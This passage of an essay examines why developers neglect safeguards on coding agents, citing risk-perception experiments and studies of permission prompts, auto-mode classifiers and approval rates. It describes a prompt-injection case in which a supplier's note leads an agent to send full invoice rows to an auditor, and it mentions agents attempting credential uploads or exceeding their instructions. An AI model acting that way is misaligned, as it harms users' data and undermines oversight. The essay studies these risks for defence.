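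Participants also tended to repeat their first choice in the second round, although the researchers had reassigned the risks. A developer who turns on bypass mode for a harmless test project might similarly leave it on after adding live credentials. Neither incentives nor misjudging the odds would fully explain that.

### Telling incentives from mistakes

If leaks cause an expected loss of $100 a session, an employee who knows the true odds but bears 1% of the loss expects to lose $1 a session. A sole owner who bears the whole loss but thinks leaks are a hundred times rarer than they are will also expect to lose $1. Both will decline a precaution that costs $2 a session. Their settings would look identical, so to tell the two causes apart, a researcher would need to vary the share of the loss and the perceived odds one at a time, or ask about each separately.

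| Observation | If incentives explain the neglect | If developers underestimate the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Developers estimate the chance of a leak, its total cost and their own share | Accurate chance, small share | Chance too low |
| A company tells developers the true odds | Little change | Tighter settings |
| A company charges leaks to the team's own budget | Tighter settings | Less change, because the charge seems unlikely |
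| The same developer handles their own secrets and their employer's | More protection for their own | Similar neglect of both |
| Developers choose settings for a contractor who will handle their personal data | Stricter than the settings they use at work | Just as loose |

The budget test needs a comparison group, since announcing a charge for leaks also reminds everyone that leaks happen. A second team could receive the reminder without the charge. Some developers will probably have both problems, and others will estimate everything correctly and still approve commands because they are tired.

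An incentive problem calls for a change in who pays. Anderson and Moore cite the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. For a leak at a company, that is usually the employer. An individual developer could not pay $1 million, and the threat of having to pay it would give them a strong reason to hide a leak. The employer can restrict what agents can access, and Anthropic already lets administrators enforce a permission mode for the whole organisation. But an employer will also underinvest in preventing leaks if its customers bear most of the loss, which is one argument for laws that require companies to disclose breaches.

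If developers misjudge the odds, they need better information, such as realistic leak rates or a warning when they give an agent access to live credentials. Higher penalties would work poorly on people who think they will never be penalized. A training course would do little for developers who already know the odds but bear 1% of the loss, and by Herley's reasoning it would waste their time. Employers can take live credentials off the machines where agents run without first working out which problem they have, and this makes a leak less harmful in either case.

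## Laboratory experiments on rare and unseen events

Most developers have no figures on how often coding agents leak secrets, so they judge the risk largely from their own sessions. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning, usually with gambles whose odds only the experimenter knows. People in these experiments often give rare losses too little weight. But even a developer who reasoned perfectly would learn very little about leaks from their own sessions.

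### What an uneventful record can rule out

Suppose deletions and leaks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a session, and the developer notices 95% of deletions but only 5% of leaks. For each type of failure, multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that the developer notices one in a given session, which can then be used to calculate the chance of noticing at least one in 500 sessions.

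- Deletion: 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095 per session, so 1 − (1 − 0.00095)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 38%
- Leak: 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per session, so 1 − (1 − 0.00005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%

In a team of 40 developers with 500 sessions each, about 16 will have had a deletion and about 16 will have had a leak. Fifteen will be able to report a deletion, but only one will be able to report a leak.

If a failure hasn't happened in *n* sessions, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is the rate *p* at which *n* sessions would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. If the developer notices only a fraction *d* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*).

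- A failure the developer always notices: 3/500 = 0.6% per session
- A failure the developer notices 5% of the time: 3/(500 × 0.05) = 12% per session

If 12% of sessions had leaks, the developer would have had about 60 leaks in those 500 sessions and still had a 5% chance of noticing none of them. The developer would need 10,000 uneventful sessions to bring the upper limit on the leak rate down to 0.6%, which would take about 20 years at two sessions per working day.

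The 12% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and few people would believe that agents leak secrets in one session out of eight. But 500 sessions with no detected leak don't show that the true rate is far lower, so a developer who thinks it is needs some other reason. The limit also depends on the probability of detecting a leak, which the developer is unlikely to know. If that probability is 20%, the limit is 3%, and if it is 1%, the limit is 60%.

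### Choices after reading the odds and after sampling

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they learn the odds of a gamble by trying it out instead of reading them. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles that paid in points worth two cents each. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons, and each click showed a random outcome from the gamble behind that button. These clicks were free, and students could make as many as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

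There were six pairs of gambles. Each student saw three of them, so every percentage in the table comes from 25 people.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
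| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The students who sampled were more willing than the readers to gamble when the rare outcome was bad, and less willing when it was good. In both cases they chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except the second.

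The third pair is the closest to a developer's choice of settings. The sure loss of 3 is like the time it takes to read permission prompts, and the 10% chance of losing 32 is like the leak that reading them might prevent. The sure loss is slightly better, since the gamble loses 3.2 on average. Twice as many students took the gamble after sampling as after reading the odds.

This was a surprise because the leading theory of risky choice predicts the opposite. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" that can differ from its probability. Small probabilities get too much weight, which would help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. But psychologists had inferred these weights almost entirely from experiments in which participants read the odds. According to Hertwig and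 colleagues, a review of 226 earlier choices between a gamble and a sure amount of equal average value found that researchers had described the odds to participants in every one.

This description-experience gap might explain why, when Redmiles and colleagues told people about a 1% chance of a hack, most protected themselves more than was worthwhile. A developer who read "1 in 10,000" on a permission prompt might be similarly overcautious. But permission prompts don't state such odds, so the experiments on sampling are probably a better guide to what developers do.

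### Small samples and low weights

Many students never saw the rare outcome. They clicked a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 18 of the 25 who sampled the 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the 32. Among those who sampled the 10% chance of losing 32, 12 saw the loss less than 10% of the time, and all 12 gambled. The other 13 saw it at least 10% of the time, and only six of them gambled.

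Small samples are right on average, but when people draw small samples of a rare event, more of them will see it too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event. About 285 will see the event twice, which is the expected number, while 323 will see it more often and 392 less often.

Experience can also mislead developers about visible failures. In the invented example, 62% of developers have noticed no deletion after 500 sessions, so experience gives them little reason to worry about deletions. The other 38% have noticed at least one in 500 sessions, which is at least twice the true rate. Experience should therefore leave most developers too relaxed about deletions and make a minority too worried, whereas nearly everybody should be too relaxed about leaks.

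Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error from small samples could account for the results. If that were the whole explanation, people would be responding sensibly to misleading evidence, and more evidence would correct them. Barron and Ursino replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains.

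The largest review of the question partly supports both explanations. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. In 36% of the choices where people decided for themselves how long to sample, they had not seen every possible outcome, and the researchers concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. But the gap persisted in the 3,681 choices where people's samples happened to match the true odds to within a tenth. Some people had evidently seen the rare outcome about as often as its true odds would predict and still given it little weight.

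The average gap was also smaller in the review, at 9.7 percentage points by the simpler of its two measures, compared with the 36 points Hertwig and colleagues had found in the original study. By the simpler measure, the gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and nearly zero when both options were gambles. The second measure, based on prospect theory, showed a larger gap between two gambles, though still a reduced one.

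This matters because it isn't obvious which kind of choice developers face. Moving live credentials off the machine is close to a sure option, because it takes some effort but removes the risk of leaking them. Reading every prompt takes time and still leaves some chance of a leak, so choosing between Manual mode and bypass mode is a choice between two gambles. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect developers to neglect precautions that work almost completely than those that work only in part. The gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer, but only when the alternative was a sure amount.

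People can give little weight even to losses they have seen many times. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, recruited 110 people as a comparison group for a study of language models. Each person chose between the same two options 100 times and saw what both had paid after every choice. In one task, the safe option always paid nothing. The gamble won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points 10% of the time, for an average loss of a tenth of a point. People took the gamble 71% of the time, although a typical participant would have seen it lose about ten times. Right after losing 10 points on it, they chose it again 67% of the time.

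Some of those choices came before the participant had seen a loss, and a mistake lost only a tenth of a point. The finding is more convincing alongside two other tasks from the same experiment. People chose the better option 91% of the time when it never yielded less than the other, but just 65% of the time when it yielded more in only half the rounds, even though its average advantage was larger in that task. People seem to go partly by which option usually turns out better.

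Safer settings do badly when developers judge them by which option turns out better most of the time. If an agent in bypass mode leaks something in one session out of 1,000, skipping the permission prompts is still more pleasant in the other 999. The developer will notice the time lost to prompts every day, but will rarely be able to point to a day when the prompts prevented anything.

Hertwig and colleagues also suggested that people rely too much on their latest experiences, which usually don't include a rare event. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Wulff and colleagues counted 21 later studies, of which ten found this effect, nine found none and two found the reverse. It is therefore unsafe to assume that relying on recent experience makes developers forget an old scare.

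### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not. People often find near misses reassuring instead of treating them as warnings.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

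In further experiments, participants decided how to operate a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. According to Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material, everyone in one of these experiments saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They also considered whether people had lowered that estimate, which could have been reasonable, since a vehicle that has come through danger several times may face less danger than the figures suggest. If developers react in the same way, a survey that asks them for probabilities will miss the effect. A developer could give the same odds of a leak before and after a close call and still approve more freely afterwards.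 A similar effect may explain why agent users rate failures they have lived through as milder.

Near misses don't always make people bolder. An article by near-miss researchers on PreventionWeb says people can take a near miss either as evidence that a threat is serious or as evidence that it is irrelevant. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated later danger when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. If an agent tries to send a file of passwords to an unknown server and the upload fails because the server is down, one developer may think "nothing got out" and carry on, while another may realise that the passwords would have leaked if the server had been working.

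If a sandbox blocked the upload instead, the developer would have better reason to feel reassured, because a safeguard worked. It would still be worth finding out why the agent tried.

Participants in these experiments who read about a near miss know that no harm followed, but a developer whose agent has exposed an access token may only assume so. If somebody copied the token, the event was a silent failure that looked like a near miss, and the developer will have learned to worry less from an incident that did harm.

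### Searching for something that is almost never there

The experiments so far concern how people judge risk. Developers who read prompts also have to spot dangerous commands, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search computer displays somewhat like airport luggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, an increase known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's team proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" begin to give up sooner.

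In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people were seeing many of these rare targets but pressing the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and food. Half of the participants could press another key to correct their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
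|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants had a correction key, rarity made no statistically significant difference to how often they missed tools. Before correcting their answers, they had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so most of the extra errors were slips they caught a moment later.

A developer who approves a prompt by habit and then reconsiders may be able to stop a long task or restore a file from Git, but uploading a credentials file can take less than a second. A delay of a few seconds before any command that sends data out would work somewhat like Fleck and Mitroff's correction key, though nobody in these studies tested such a delay on permission prompts.

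Slips of the finger probably don't explain the whole effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that the effect applied much to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. In its own experiments, planting extra targets did reduce the effect, which makes this method a candidate for training.

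Performance can fall much further when targets are rarer still. In Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, covered millions of searches, but part of the difference may be because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

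The rarest items in the game appeared less than about once in 670 searches. Dangerous prompts may be far rarer. If a session has 60 prompts and one session in 1,000 contains a prompt that would cause a leak, the developer is looking for one prompt in 60,000.

Knowing that something is important helps people find it to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Developers who consider leaks much worse than deletions may therefore still be poor at catching leaks if leaks are rarer.

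Reading a command in a prompt differs from scanning a picture. In the closest experiment, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people did simulated office work with 300 emails, some of them attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. The 1% condition included only three attacks, so it gives a rough measure of any one person's performance, but the result agrees with the picture searches.

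When software filters out most attacks, the remaining ones become rarer, and people become more likely to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox". The same could happen to a developer whose agent blocks obviously dangerous commands and passes the doubtful ones on for approval. The filter can still help. Suppose it removes 90% of dangerous commands and the developer's miss rate rises from 30% to 70%. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, 70 would get through instead of 300, but a company that assumed its developers would stay as alert as before would expect only 30.

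The search experiments don't cover leaks that alertness cannot prevent. A careful enough person could find the hammer whenever it was in the picture. But a prompt to install a poisoned dependency may look exactly like a prompt to install a safe package, and then developers will miss it however rare or common poisoned packages are.

### Blame when the result comes late

Some leaks are discovered months after the session that caused them, and the developer then has to work out what went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem over a much shorter delay, using a naval strategy game.

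Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another how many should attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw the final score at the end. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players and found that scores depended mostly on when players sent defenders and less on when they sent attackers. Sending defenders late and gradually tended to work best.

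After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, often without changing their defence. Parakh and Feigh concluded that players had trouble telling which of their decisions, and which adviser's recommendations, had caused the loss. They suggested that players may have blamed losses on too little defence and held aircraft back from the attack to compensate.

The experiment does not show that delay caused the error. Every player got the same kind of feedback, so there was no comparison group with quicker results, and the score was on screen throughout the game. The researchers also inferred what players blamed for a loss from what the players changed, but a player may have changed the attack only because it seemed easier to change.

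Still, a developer who learns of a leak has a much harder problem than these players. Over 500 sessions with 60 prompts each, the developer gives 30,000 approvals, and the cause may be a package that somebody else installed. Without a log of commands and connections, the developer can easily tighten the wrong setting, for instance by requiring approval for more file edits when the key leaked through a build tool. Developers may therefore learn less from a discovered leak than from a deletion, whose cause is usually the last thing the agent did.

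### When the loss stays hidden

In the gambling experiments, every loss that a person drew appeared on the screen. An experiment that modeled leaks more realistically would hide most of them. In the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, somebody who clicks seven times has a 48% chance of seeing no loss. If the computer displayed only one loss in 20 and showed a zero in place of the others, that chance would be 97%. Hiding losses should therefore make the effect of small samples much worse.

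People give little weight to losses they have seen, but it is less clear that this matters for leaks, since most developers will never have seen one. The finding may apply better to small deletions, or to an agent's repeated but apparently harmless attempts to read a credentials file.

The psychologists also counted events with probabilities of up to 20% as rare, whereas a leak may happen once in thousands of sessions. At such rates, a developer's judgment of the risk depends almost entirely on whether they have any information besides their own experience. Unlike the participants in the sampling experiments, developers read about leaks and hear warnings, but a headline doesn't give the odds. Developers who have seen no leaks in their own sessions may think that leaks only happen to other people.

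The low-prevalence effect appears to depend less on feedback than on how rarely targets appear. Wolfe and colleagues told people whether their answers were right, while Fleck and Mitroff did not, and both found similar miss rates when people could not correct themselves. A long run of displays with nothing in them is enough to make people careless, even if they never hear that they were right. A long run of harmless prompts could have the same effect.

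These studies do not show whether people allow for failures they know they would not notice. An experimenter could run the losing gamble for 100 rounds with three groups. The first would see every loss. The second would see one loss in 20 and learn only at the end that the rest were being deducted from their pay. The third would have the same hidden losses but would know from the start that the screen showed only one in 20. If the third group gambled as much as the second, just telling developers that leaks are hard to notice would probably not change their settings.

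## What people approve when an agent asks

Searching pictures and choosing between gambles only resemble answering permission prompts. Experiments that planted dangerous requests among ordinary ones, and usage records from companies that make coding agents, provide more direct evidence. People in these studies approved many requests they should have refused. It is harder to tell whether they were more careful about deletions than about leaks, because Anthropic, which published the largest experiment, did not report the two separately.

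### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, since only the text on the screen had changed.

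The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate the rest of the comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful on the commands the classifier wrongly allowed, where a second reviewer is most needed.

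The testers had no work or credentials of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than somebody working alone to a deadline. It is also unclear who they were, since Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't distinguish careful testers from lucky ones.

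The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, but Anthropic does not say what share of harmless prompts they refused. If that share was also 13.6%, they were not detecting danger. If it was about 3%, as it generally is for Claude Code users, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt as a harmless one, though they still approved most of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and the article does not list the planted commands. If they closely matched the classifier's written rules, the test would have made the classifier look better than it is in ordinary use. Anthropic had written in an earlier engineering article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. This can be consistent with the newer article's claims, because few testers seem to have reviewed carefully. Simon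 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Anthropic published no breakdown by type of command, which is the most important omission here. If half the planted commands were deletions and half were leaks, testers could have refused 25% of the deletions and 2% of the leaks, or the reverse, and the overall result would be about the same.

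### Fatigue and missing information

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic attributes such declines to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them.

Part of the decline could instead come from how the vendor timed the planted commands. If it planted them at a set time, the later group would contain more careless people, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment. Testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts after seeing 50 of them, much as people miss more targets in picture searches when targets are rare. An experiment with a break in the middle could distinguish this from fatigue, because a break should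 help a tired reviewer but not one who has learned to expect harmless prompts.

The decline, whatever its cause, explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Some testers may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes" from using agents themselves, and others may not have understood what they were approving.

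Missing information mattered a good deal in a smaller experiment. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made it.

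The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different amount of information.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
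| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half the unsafe requests, although they made just 12 decisions and half the requests were malicious. Showing more information helped. Arranging it around the consequence of the request helped slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance. However, reading the log instead of the short description would add about 22 minutes to a session with 60 prompts.

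Public reports of accidents also point to uninformative prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information (some reports fell into both groups). One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Even a well-rested developer would learn little from that prompt without opening the file.

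### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in its earlier article. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says the high rate suggests many users approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that developers approve harmful requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9%. A developer who approves 97% refuses 30, and the harmful one may or may not be among them. Harmful requests must outnumber refusals before the approval rate alone can prove that the developer approved any of them.

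- 1 harmful request in 1,000 prompts, 30 refusals: possibly no harmful approvals
- 50 harmful requests in 1,000 prompts, 30 refusals: at least 20 harmful approvals

A 97% approval rate therefore proves error only if more than 3% of prompts are harmful, and the true share is probably lower. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a second AI agent that answers Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed such a review, and the reviewer refused seven, about 1%. The same reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. If it does roughly as well on real requests, about 1% of those it reviewed were harmful. Claude Code's prompts may differ, but on these figures a reviewer can approve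 99% of real requests and still catch most dangerous ones.

The overall approval rate also gives almost no information about how people treat the rare harmful request. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, people who behaved like those shown the short description in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would approve 91.6% of all requests. Approving every unsafe request would raise that figure only to 91.7%.

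Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude presents one for approval. The contrast shows that users don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they want the software built differently, not because they think it's dangerous. A plan also contains many steps. If a developer objects to 3% of steps, the chance of objecting to at least one in a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, so the same level of attention could produce both figures. The planted commands are much better evidence of carelessness, because approving one was always a mistake.

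### Settings that remove the prompt

Many developers avoid approval prompts by writing rules that allow commands in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. These seem to be percentages of all active command-line users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A rule that covers every Python command lets the agent run any program written in Python, including one that empties a folder or uploads a password file.

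Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, but it does not say how many. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's configuration always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

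These settings are evidence that developers accept a good deal of risk, or don't realise how much a short rule permits, but not that they worry about deletions more than leaks. A developer who feared only deletions would have little reason to write a rule allowing Python, which can delete files as easily as it can send them. Bypass mode removes the prompts for both, apart from Claude Code's check on commands that would erase the home directory or the disk. The behaviour fits a general dislike of interruptions better than a greater fear of deletions.

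Auto mode now ignores the broadest allow-rules, so those rules matter less than they did in June. They still apply in other modes.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a production database was a 7 and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10. It also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

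Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. The experiment with planted commands makes this plausible, but the comparison of flagged sessions is weak evidence. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though harm was equally common in both. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often because they run longer, or because attempts blocked by the classifier also raise flags. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The people who chose auto mode may also have worked on different projects.

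A model that reads session records can find a deleted database or an upload that the agent made openly. It would have more trouble finding a poisoned dependency that copies files in the background, because the record may show only that the agent installed a package. The figures could therefore understate silent failures in both modes. Anthropic does not separate leaks from deletions here either.

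### More autonomy and more interruptions

Developers who stop reading approval prompts can still supervise an agent by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that interruptions rose from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) among people with about ten Claude Code sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Experienced users also relied more on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

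Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. The company also mentions other possible reasons for the pattern. Claude Code defaulted to manual approval at the time, so new users had often not yet chosen a setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

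The groups probably contain different kinds of people, too. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anybody who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day. These heavy users might have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same accounts over time to show that experience changes people's behavior.

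Normalization of deviance could explain the rise in automatic approval, but so could users correctly learning that the agent is usually reliable. The modest rise in interruptions is some evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same data by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

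Interruptions also protect developers far better against some failures than others. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is a security concern. An upload can finish before anybody has read the command, so developers who switch from approving actions to watching them could be reasonably well protected against slow, visible mistakes but badly protected against leaks.

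### Deletions and leaks on the command line

A browser game provides the breakdown that Anthropic's study lacks. Players have one minute to approve or deny a coding agent's commands, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, which introduced the game. In scalex.dev's later post, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

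| Type of command | Example | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Add a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Contact an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the task | Open a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed commands that exposed credentials about three times as often as obviously destructive ones. Of the findings in these studies, this one best matches the claim that people guard against deletions more than leaks. But scalex.dev chose the destructive commands because they were obvious, such as the well-known command that wipes a disk, and the game has no comparable group of obvious leaks. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a developer would meet at work, and the players were volunteers racing a clock.

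Players often failed to see what a command would do. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script, but 64.7% of players approved the command. On average, players missed three commands that ran disguised scripts like this one 52.5% of the time, and other commands that sent data out or ran untrusted code 28.4% of the time. Even the lower rate was more than twice the rate for destructive commands.

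Players also refused many harmless commands. They turned down 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which developers do routinely and can undo by rebuilding the project. Many seem to have reacted to the form of a deletion command rather than to what it would destroy. They refused a harmless change to the project's package download address even more often, 59% of the time, so deletion was not their only concern.

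### Deletions and exposure in plain words

People may treat deletion and exposure more alike if someone tells them plainly what will happen. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The analysis covered 113 people. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Everyone saw the same descriptions in everyday language, such as "Read your private messages".

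In one group, 34 people decided on every action. Twelve (35.3%) let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number let it read their bank transactions, as did the same number for their private messages. A second group of 44 people decided only on actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never do it.

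| Unrequested action | Decided on everything | Decided on referred actions | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 63% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |

The last column includes actions that went ahead automatically under a standing rule. Yan does not publish the number of automatic deletions, but it can be calculated from the published totals. Five people let the assistant delete things without asking, and one banned deletion. Two people allowed access to private information, and ten banned it.

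Taken together, the three groups show no sign of a general tendency to protect files more than privacy. The second group approved the deletion least often, by a small margin, but the people who set rules let it through most often. Across all 113 people, the deletion and the reading of private messages each went ahead 50 times, and the reading of bank records 47 times. The exact tie in the first group is partly luck, since 12 approvals among 34 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 52%.

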